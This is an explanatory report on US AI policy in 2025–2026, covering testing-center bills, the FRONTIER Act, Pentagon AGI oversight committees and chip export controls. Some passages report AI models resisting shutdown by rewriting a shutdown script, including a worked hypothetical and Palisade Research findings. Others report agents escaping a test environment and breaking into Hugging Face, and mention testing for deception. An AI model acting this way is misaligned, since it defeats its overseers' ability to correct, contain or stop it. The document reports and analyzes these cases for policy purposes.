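The fiscal 2026 act did not take up the proposal to write a federal AI testing institute into law, as far as public summaries show. The five provisions that Americans for Responsible Innovation counted as wins all concern the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

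Young reintroduced the Senate bill in February 2026 with the same three partners. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct NIST to establish the center within 90 days and limit it to public information and information that companies volunteer. It lists 17 functions, from examining safeguards against the use of AI for weapons to keeping a list of occupations that need training. An office with a small budget would struggle to do all of them well.

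Meanwhile, the administration was giving other agencies a large part of the work. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for identifying and assessing the models. The order has them consult other agencies, so the center may still take part but does not lead.

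Two days later Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft of a much larger bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have written the center into law, with $100 million a year for three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that the center would also have overseen the new rules for large developers. This was the first proposal to combine a sizable budget for the center with mandatory requirements for companies.

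*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, criticized its limits on state AI laws. Lieu, who had introduced the 2024 bill with Obernolte, and other leaders of a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

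A single bill would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided the draft and sent each piece to the committee that handled its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The center went to the Science Committee, and the rules for developers went to Energy and Commerce.

The center did worse in this division than the 29 to 0 vote suggests. The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, authorized $20 million a year, a fifth of the earlier sum. It let the center hire at most 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, with pay capped at the vice president's salary, well below what leading AI companies offer. In committee, Obernolte proposed raising the funding to $100 million and lifting the limit on experts, but withdrew both amendments.

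Members expanded the center's work to include standards for AI agents and, at the request of George Whitesides, a California Democrat, the study of AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. Testing would remain voluntary, and the center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the rules for developers on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The sponsors presented the bill as a national standard for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

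The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) neither funds nor mentions the center. It would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that this summer's bill would provide $100 million a year for the center, but that figure comes from the June draft.

The duties build up in three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties above it in the table.

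| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
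| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | submit to continuing assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed, with a report at least every six months |

The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, so the bill would cover a developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company reach a dangerous ability with half the computing power, the bill would not cover that company until Congress amended it.

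The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company whose plan allowed the release of almost anything could easily pass. In the assessment, the licensed verifier must also judge whether the plan is good enough, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The comparison is difficult, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

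The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Willful violators could face ten years in prison. The executive branch, including the president, would have no other lawful way to restrict a model because of such a risk. Lau and colleagues report that a month before the bill appeared, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls. The bill would make such improvised action harder, though an administration could still cite another reason, such as espionage.

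Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have milder tools that it can use before a catastrophe is imminent. Dividing the June draft created a related gap. The June text of H.R. 9363 forbids any government to use information that a developer shared with the center to regulate that developer's related activity. If a developer voluntarily let the center test an unreleased model, and the center found that the model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the company's lawyers could argue that the result counts as such information and that the Secretary could not base an emergency order on it. Companies might not volunteer for tests without this protection, but because of it, the government could learn of a danger through one office and have to wait for a private verifier to find it again before acting.

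The FRONTIER Act came out the same week it became known that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not stay secret (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would treat loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, but it does not specify how to keep a model contained during testing. Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, asked for containment language and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

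That vote did not happen. In September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill on the House floor in December. In November, Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

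Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a stricter alternative on November 10. Their bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate each one, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances to replace the government. Because their bill went to the Intelligence Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, part of it might later have a route into the defense act that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

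### The commerce committees and the defense bill

No public report describes an attempt to add the FRONTIER Act or the center to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The main AI provision described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* is a program for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department. Obernolte planned a separate vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred his bill to Energy and Commerce and to Science, so an attempt to add it to the defense act would go through the leaders of both committees and the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

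The defense act can carry civilian AI provisions when congressional leaders agree. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organized civilian AI research across the government, as part of the fiscal 2021 defense act. H.R. 9363 would amend that law, so the institute's subject matter alone did not rule it out. The institute's supporters had bills from both committees with jurisdiction and a letter signed by leading AI companies, but they apparently lacked the consent of one senior senator and the House leadership.

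A committee vote also does less for these proposals than for defense provisions, because it does not put them into a bill that will probably pass. Their opponents need only wait, and in December 2026 Democrats can expect a better position in January, as Republicans could in 2024. Cantwell, who wrote the original Senate bill, is likely to return as chair of the Commerce Committee, where she could approve the center's inclusion in a defense bill instead of asking Cruz to approve it. The prospect of a better position also gives Trahan less reason to accept a compromise this month, although any bill she passes in 2027 will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

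## The Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress did not pass a statute for the civilian testing institute, but section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Defense Department to form a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match or exceed people at most or all intellectual tasks. Section 1533 requires a separate team to work out how to assess the models the department uses. Neither section imposes requirements on the companies that build AI. A separate Senate bill of September 2025 would have required developers of the largest models to take part in government testing before release, but it does not appear to have received a committee vote.

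### What section 1535 requires

Congress gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026, to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. When Trump signed the act, the investor Steve Feinberg and Marine Corps General Christopher Mahoney held those posts.

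The other members are the second-ranking officers of the five armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the department's AI chief, and the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and the budget. Officials at this level can move money and give orders, unlike a panel of technical staff. The list leaves out the independent testing office and the under secretary for policy, who helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may go ahead under Directive 3000.09. The Secretary may add both.

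The committee has six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks
- forecast, over several time horizons, how AI models and related technologies could lead to AGI
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- analyze how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect future commanders
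- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI
- analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defenses against it

The forecast must cover current models, computing infrastructure, new chip designs, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The committee's strategy must set out ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in the use of advanced AI and prevent its misuse. The committee must also assess whether people will be able to override the AI. Congress required the guardrails only "to the extent practical", so the committee could conclude that some kinds of combat move too fast for a person to make the decisions.

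The act does not define AGI. It uses the fiscal 2019 defense act's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers several kinds of system, including those that learn from data and those that act in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. The only test for the future systems covered by the policy is that they be more advanced than existing ones, and the section gives no date for the comparison. If "existing" refers to the day Trump signed the act, the policy must cover the stronger models that companies have released since. If it refers to whatever exists at a given time, the policy stops covering a model once it exists. The ambiguity matters less for the strategy, which covers "advanced or general purpose" AI and so includes current models.

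The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to the defense committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. But the department's reports on autonomous weapons go only to Congress. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

### From a Senate bill to the act

Mike Rounds, one of the four sponsors of the 2023 Senate amendments on AI, introduced a bill for such a committee on July 31, 2025. It had one Democratic cosponsor, according to AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025). LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the Senate defense bill as its companion, which suggests that the defense bill included the same or similar language.

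The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 3838* (2025) includes section 235, an "initiative on studying advanced artificial intelligence, national security, and strategic competition", among the research provisions. The heading suggests a research effort rather than a committee of senior officials. The enacted section 1535 may include some of section 235's content, but it mostly follows the order of Rounds's bill and has the same members, co-chairs and deadlines.

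U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025) and the act differ on these points:

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | advanced AI, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | none |
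| Policy on evaluating and governing future AI | not required | required |
| Guardrails | ethical and policy | ethical, policy and technical, to maintain human decision-making and prevent misuse |
| Human override of AI | not mentioned | committee must assess it |
| Paying for AI | purchase commitments, loans, loan guarantees and public-private partnerships | broad estimate of money, staff and infrastructure |
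| Minimum number of meetings | none | one every three months |

It is unclear whether the final negotiators made these changes or senators had already revised Rounds's language before they passed their bill in October. Unlike the nuclear ban of 2023, the proposal gained substance before becoming law. Rounds proposed a strategy for the "adoption" of AGI, while the enacted strategy is for its "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight".

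The compromise dropped the definition of AGI, which is a small weakness. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had to borrow IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people "across any task". A system could meet Rounds's test of "most" tasks years before it met IBM's. Thirteen senior officials with different definitions in mind could easily write a vague forecast. But the committee can plan for a dangerous system without first agreeing that it is AGI.

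### What the committee has done

In March 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee, and suggested topics related to competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues, who report the letter, found nothing public as of June 30 showing whether the department had set up the committee on time or held a meeting. The law does not require the department to announce either. The committee only has to publish the January report, so it could have published nothing by early December without missing a deadline.

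If the committee started on time, it would have met only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so busy members may send subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a dispute between the services. They add that the department has used such committees before to get work moving on software and autonomous systems. They mainly advise Congress to keep asking about the committee, especially in the eleven months between its report and its end date, when it has no further document to deliver.

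With Honor, an outside group, proposes in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) that the next defense bill add threats from AGI to the duties of the department's AI chief. This would let the work continue after the committee expires in 2027, because the AI chief's office does not expire then. Basumallik and colleagues do not list the idea among the main AI subjects in the two armed services committees' fiscal 2027 bills.

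### Section 1533 and the models in use

Section 1533 covers AI that the department runs or may soon buy. It orders the Secretary to set up a cross-functional team led by the department's AI chief. The team includes technology and purchasing officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force departments and technology officials from the combatant commands. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team's purpose is to provide a common framework for evaluating models and enabling their "rapid development or procurement".

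The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers built a model, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for models the department is considering, create a process for approving each use of AI, and match the depth of an assessment to the risk of the use. The same model should need less scrutiny when it drafts routine letters than when it recommends targets. The department may rely on assessments by other agencies, so tests at the Commerce Department's center could count.

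The work has four deadlines:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | name the offices that will lead on AI in each functional area |
| June 1, 2027 | finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | finish assessing all major AI systems |

The department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each step. The first briefing would have been in the summer of 2026, but such briefings are not public. The team ends in December 2030. Another office then takes over its duties and reports on them each year for three years.

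Only "major" AI systems must be assessed. A system is major if it affects an information system that the department rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm, is used by at least 500 people in the department each year, and supports military operations or the department's other work. Systems still in research or testing do not count.

Basumallik and colleagues object that these limits may exempt the most dangerous uses. A few dozen planners could use a very powerful model for decisions about a war, and the section would not require anyone to assess it. Some limit is reasonable, because the department has many minor AI tools and few qualified testers. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. The risk of each use would be a better one, and the section already requires the team to set assessment levels by it.

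Critics also say the department is moving too slowly. Developers release new models many times a year, while the department has until 2028 to assess the ones it has. Hegseth's order for vendors to accept any lawful use and Trump's order to buy advanced models faster both came before the framework was due, so the purchasing rules may be settled before the team has decided how to judge what the department buys.

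The Secretary must assess a system and brief the committees, but Congress did not say what happens if the system performs badly, so the Secretary may keep using it.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted rules that would bind developers directly. On September 29, 2025, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The bill would have the Energy Department run a testing program for the most advanced models. The department's laboratories have long experience with classified weapons work.

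Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material including the model's code, training data and weights. No one could release such a model without meeting these duties, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Testers would look for signs that a model might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an adversary build weapons. The Energy Department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

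The bill gives the government less power to stop a model than the penalties suggest. A developer must take part in the program before release, but the model does not have to reach any set score. The Energy Department could block a company that refused to cooperate, and could perhaps delay another by asking for more material, but it could not forbid a release because of poor test results. That power would have to come from the permanent system that Congress might create later.

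Opponents can argue that a central program holding the weights of every leading model would be an exceptional target for spies, and that compulsory testing could delay American companies while Chinese ones carry on. The theft risk is serious, though testers could reduce it by examining models on the developers' servers. The delay would depend on how many testers the Energy Department could hire, which no one would know until after the bill took effect.

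The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had introduced a bill earlier that month to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The committee does not appear to have voted on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which will lapse on January 3, 2027. Blumenthal sits on the Armed Services Committee, but adding a duty on civilian developers to the defense act would have required the Commerce Committee's consent.

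### A model that resists being shut down

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in a month. In a final test, engineers tell the model they are about to shut it down, and it rewrites the shutdown script so it can finish its task. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models did this in experiments, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

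Section 1535 would not require the company to do anything, nor would it ensure that the steering committee learned of the test. If the committee did learn of it, the test would fall within its work, because the committee must assess whether people can override advanced AI. It could then include a paragraph on the test in its January report and improve the department's strategy for using such models.

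The company's release could also go ahead under section 1533, because the department would have a duty only if it adopted the model. A trial with 40 analysts would fall short of the 500-user threshold. If thousands of staff used the model with a high-impact system, the Secretary would have to assess it, and a competent assessment should catch the problem if it applies the department's 2020 ethical principles. However, the section does not name those principles, and Hegseth's January memo took a narrower view. The security terms that Congress ordered for defense contracts would probably not help, because they target theft and sabotage, and nobody has tampered with this model.

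The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply to the company itself. Releasing the model for 30 days without taking part in the program would cost the company at least $30 million. If it took part, federal testers would look for this behavior and report what they found. The company could still release the model, knowing that the government had the results. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act of 2026 would go further, but a single altered script in a test might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk.

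Other bills from 2025 would apply only if someone reported a danger or was harmed. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May, would protect an engineer who reported a serious danger to the government. The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue a developer for harm from a defective AI product. Neither would require a developer to fix a model before release, though the prospect of a lawsuit might persuade it to.

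### First step or substitute for regulation

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed both sections and argued that section 1533 gives oversight of military AI a lasting institutional basis and will set precedents. Lawfare notes that section 1535 deals with future AI capabilities, while many of the act's other provisions deal with current ones. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the committee could be a "forcing function", a deadline that makes an overloaded department do planning it would otherwise neglect.

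A planning committee makes sense for the military. The Pentagon will have to decide how much to rely on systems that may be hard to control, and its leaders will decide better if they have thought about it before a crisis. Detailed limits on AGI would have been hard to write into law in 2025, when even the sponsors could not agree on a definition. The committee was also modest enough to pass in a bill that needed votes from both parties.

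Critics can reply that a committee lets members of Congress say they have dealt with AGI without placing new duties on the companies trying to build it. Much of the mandate also concerns adoption and adversaries, so the report could end up as an argument for buying advanced AI faster, in line with Hegseth's memo. Even Basumallik and colleagues, who support the committee, warn that it could become a "box-checking exercise".

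There is little evidence that the committee has displaced regulation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill faced an unsympathetic chairman in a different committee and would probably have stalled even without section 1535. The criticism is fairer as a description of what Congress has enacted on AGI, which is a requirement that one department plan for it.

The report is due four weeks after the new Congress convenes, as the Armed Services Committees begin work on the fiscal 2028 bill. If it describes workable tests of whether people can override a model, the committees could require models to pass those tests before the military can buy them.

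## Export controls on AI chips

The Pentagon's steering committee must study whether an adversary could build AGI, but it has no power to slow that adversary down. Members of Congress who want to do so have focused on chips. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025 as part of its defense bill, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced AI chips. Negotiators removed it from the fiscal 2026 act but kept limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies. Members of both parties are now trying to add stricter chip rules to the fiscal 2027 act.

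### Why chips count as an AI risk

Developers train frontier models by running calculations on thousands of chips. Several of the testing and licensing bills would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H200, announced in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and can sustain perhaps 40 percent of that rate over a long training run. At the sustained rate, 30,000 H200s would need a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. A developer with only 3,000 would need more than two and a half years, and the finished model would be out of date.

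Governments can control chips more easily than the other things an AI developer needs, such as research papers and published models, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. American firms, above all Nvidia and AMD, design most of them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The department can block or allow these exports without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains.

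Supporters of the controls fear that China would use the chips to build more advanced AI systems, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. People worried about the most dangerous models have another reason to support the controls. Congress can order American developers to test their models but cannot order Chinese developers to do the same, so limiting China's access to chips is one of the few ways it can delay a dangerous model there. The delay might also let American developers spend longer on testing, because they would be less afraid of a rival overtaking them.

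That last step is the weakest, since none of the chip bills requires American developers to use the extra time for safety. Chinese developers can also make up part of the shortfall by training more efficiently, renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones or starting from a model an American company has published. The controls therefore probably delay Chinese models without preventing them, and people disagree about how long the delay is.

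### One order under the GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Suppose a Chinese cloud company had ordered 10,000 restricted chips from Nvidia while the act was in force:

1. Nvidia would have applied to the Commerce Department for an export license, as it already had to.
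2. It would have had to offer the chips to American buyers first, giving them a right of first refusal.
3. If an American startup and a university together wanted 6,000, Nvidia would have had to sell those chips to them.
4. To export the other 4,000, it would have had to certify that no American orders were waiting, that the export would not create a backlog, and that the Chinese buyer was not getting better terms.
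5. The department could then have granted or refused the license. Without the certification it would have had to refuse.

The act protected American supply and did not forbid sales to China as such. If American demand had collapsed, all 10,000 chips could have gone to the Chinese company under a license. But in 2025 demand for AI chips exceeded supply, so Nvidia would have had trouble making the certification, and the act might have been almost a ban in practice.

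The provision's effect would have depended largely on what counted as a backlog. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips compete with its older models for some of the same memory and manufacturing capacity. A strict reading would have blocked sales of an older chip as long as any American customer was waiting for a Blackwell, even if none was waiting for the older chip.

### Who supported it and who stopped it

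The Senate passed its bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20 in October 2025. Microsoft publicly endorsed the act, Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it supported it, and Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation were also in favor. Microsoft and Amazon had a commercial interest in the act. They are among the chip industry's largest customers and compete with Chinese cloud companies, and the act would reportedly have made it easier for them to ship chips to their own data centers abroad.

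Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the act would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia already served Americans first, the certification would have been little more than paperwork. Paperwork and uncertain licenses could also drive buyers to other suppliers, but that is a smaller harm than the one Nvidia described.

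The White House opposed the act too. David Sacks, Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, favored selling American chips widely so that other countries would build on American technology. Negotiators removed the section from the defense bill amid this opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* connects the removal to a meeting between Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The timing suggests that Huang's lobbying helped, but Sacks had taken the same view for months, so the meeting may only have confirmed a decision already made.

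The House bill apparently had no matching provision, which made the Senate's easier to drop. To keep it, House Republicans would have had to accept a Senate proposal that the president, a fellow Republican, disliked.

On December 8, 2025, the day after negotiators published the compromise text of the defense bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule implementing the decision. It requires third-party testing of the chips and limits sales of each model to China to half of that model's US sales.

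The department also required sellers to show that there was enough supply for American customers. This was a milder form of the priority for American buyers that the administration had kept out of the statute. The department can drop this condition on its own at any time, whereas dropping the GAIN AI Act's requirement would have needed Congress's agreement.

### The limits on investment that survived

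Congress kept a different China measure in the same act, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. It gives a statutory basis to Treasury Department rules that restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies.

Under rules in force since January 2025, US investors may not buy a stake in a Chinese company that is developing an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the model takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, they can generally invest but must notify the Treasury. The rules also bar investment in some Chinese chip and quantum computing companies.

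The 2026 law expands the outbound investment rules, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Congress added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered sectors. It also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (under the Maduro government) to the list of countries, which had included only China, with Hong Kong and Macau. The law covers a company if people or firms from the listed countries together own half of it, or if one of those countries directs it. An investor can ask the government for confidential, non-binding advice on a planned deal. The Treasury may publish a list of covered companies but does not have to. Congress authorized $150 million for the work and gave the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to finish it.

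Negotiators kept these investment limits and dropped the GAIN AI Act for several reasons. Most of the rules, which grew out of an order President Biden signed in 2023, already applied to investors. Congress had also debated the limits for longer than the GAIN AI Act, which was in its first year in 2025. The Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an earlier version of the limits to its fiscal 2024 defense bill, but negotiators removed it after the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee objected. By 2025 that committee had a new chairman, and the two chambers had settled most of their differences.

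Trump's position on the two measures also differed. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum that favored tighter limits on investment in Chinese technology, and the COINS Act leaves the Treasury to write the detailed rules. The GAIN AI Act would have reduced the president's freedom to trade chip sales for Chinese concessions. It would also have threatened the revenue of one of the world's most valuable companies, whereas American investment in Chinese technology had already fallen sharply. The ban on DeepSeek in the Pentagon, which also became law in the fiscal 2026 act, likewise cost American firms little.

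The investment limits probably matter less for AI risk than the chip provision would have. Chinese AI companies can raise money at home, but no Chinese manufacturer can yet supply enough chips as good as Nvidia's.

### Congressional review of chip sales

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875. The bill would require licenses to export advanced chips to China, Russia and other "countries of concern". The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving a license, as the government already does for major arms sales.

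The department could approve Nvidia's license for the order of 10,000 chips but would have to wait while the committees reviewed the buyer. Congress could block the license by passing a resolution, but the president could veto it, and an override requires two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has reviewed arms sales this way for decades and has never stopped one by resolution. The review would therefore be a weak barrier to a president determined to sell.

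The main value of the AI OVERWATCH Act might be the information it would give the committees. According to licensing records that Mast released on November 19, 2026, and that Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they could perform 10^26 operations in under three weeks. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Had the act been in force, the committees would have learned of the Tencent license before the department granted it rather than months afterwards.

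The bill drew opposition from the right in January. Sacks endorsed a post accusing it of limiting Trump's authority. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, argued that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight sales" to China. That was wrong, because the bill would let Congress block a license but not grant one. She also complained, accurately, that the bill would take power from Trump. Mast wanted it to do so, and he accused her of repeating Nvidia's talking points.

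Besides the review, the bill contains an outright ban on the most powerful chips, the terms of which have changed. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, described a version that cut the ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwell from two years to 18 months. By November the ban had become permanent and also covered remote access to the chips. A member who supports "the AI OVERWATCH Act" may therefore mean either the temporary ban or the permanent one.

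### Tracking, equipment and rented chips

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, addresses chips that are sold legally and then smuggled to China. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the bill in the House. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached a prohibited user.

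One proposed method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes three milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 300 kilometers of the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so a chip there would need over 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the answer arrive sooner, and if he disconnected the chip, the manufacturer would notice that it had stopped answering.

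The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since weakened that objection by deploying its own anti-smuggling software, Fleet Intelligence. According to The Standard, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. But software that a willing customer installs is easier to build than a mechanism that must work even when the customer is trying to hide a chip.

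The MATCH Act (S. 4281 in the Senate, H.R. 8170 in the House), sponsored in the Senate by Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, concerns sales of chipmaking machines to China. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make essential equipment for chip factories. Congress can't order foreign governments to stop these sales, though some press accounts describe the bill that way. It can threaten wider American controls on foreign suppliers whose governments do not adopt similar rules, and many of those suppliers depend on American parts. The bill also covers maintenance. Chipmaking machines need regular service, so China could lose output from equipment it already owns.

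The bill would make it harder for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to supply a substitute for the 10,000 chips on order, but it would not affect the order itself.

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them. For example, it could pay a data center in Malaysia to use 10,000 Nvidia chips and train a model over the internet, and the tracking system would show every chip where it should be. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed as a standalone bill in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of remote access. To curb the same practice, the department issued an interim rule in mid-November that restricts shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule is less targeted than the act because it also affects data centers with no Chinese customers, and a later administration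 could withdraw it.

Lau and colleagues list another bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), as part of the language lawmakers were circulating in November. It has received much less attention than the other bills. Reuters, The Standard and The Business Times all count the remote-access bill as the fourth in the group and do not mention BLADE.

### Where the bills stand in the fiscal 2027 talks

Press accounts disagree about whether the chip bills are already in the Senate's defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version "already includes" three of them. Banks's office was more exact in July, saying the three would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer on the floor. The full Senate never took up the bill, so it never voted on the package.

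As late as October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, not a version amended by the full Senate. No press account reports that the House text includes any of the chip bills.

| Bill | House action on the separate bill | In the Senate manager's amendment, July | In language for the final act, November |
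|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | approved by Foreign Affairs Committee | yes, with an 18-month ban | yes, with a permanent ban |
| Chip Security Act | approved by Foreign Affairs Committee | yes | yes |
| MATCH Act | approved by Foreign Affairs Committee | yes | yes |
| BLADE Act | none reported | no | yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | passed by the House | no | partly, through the AI OVERWATCH text |

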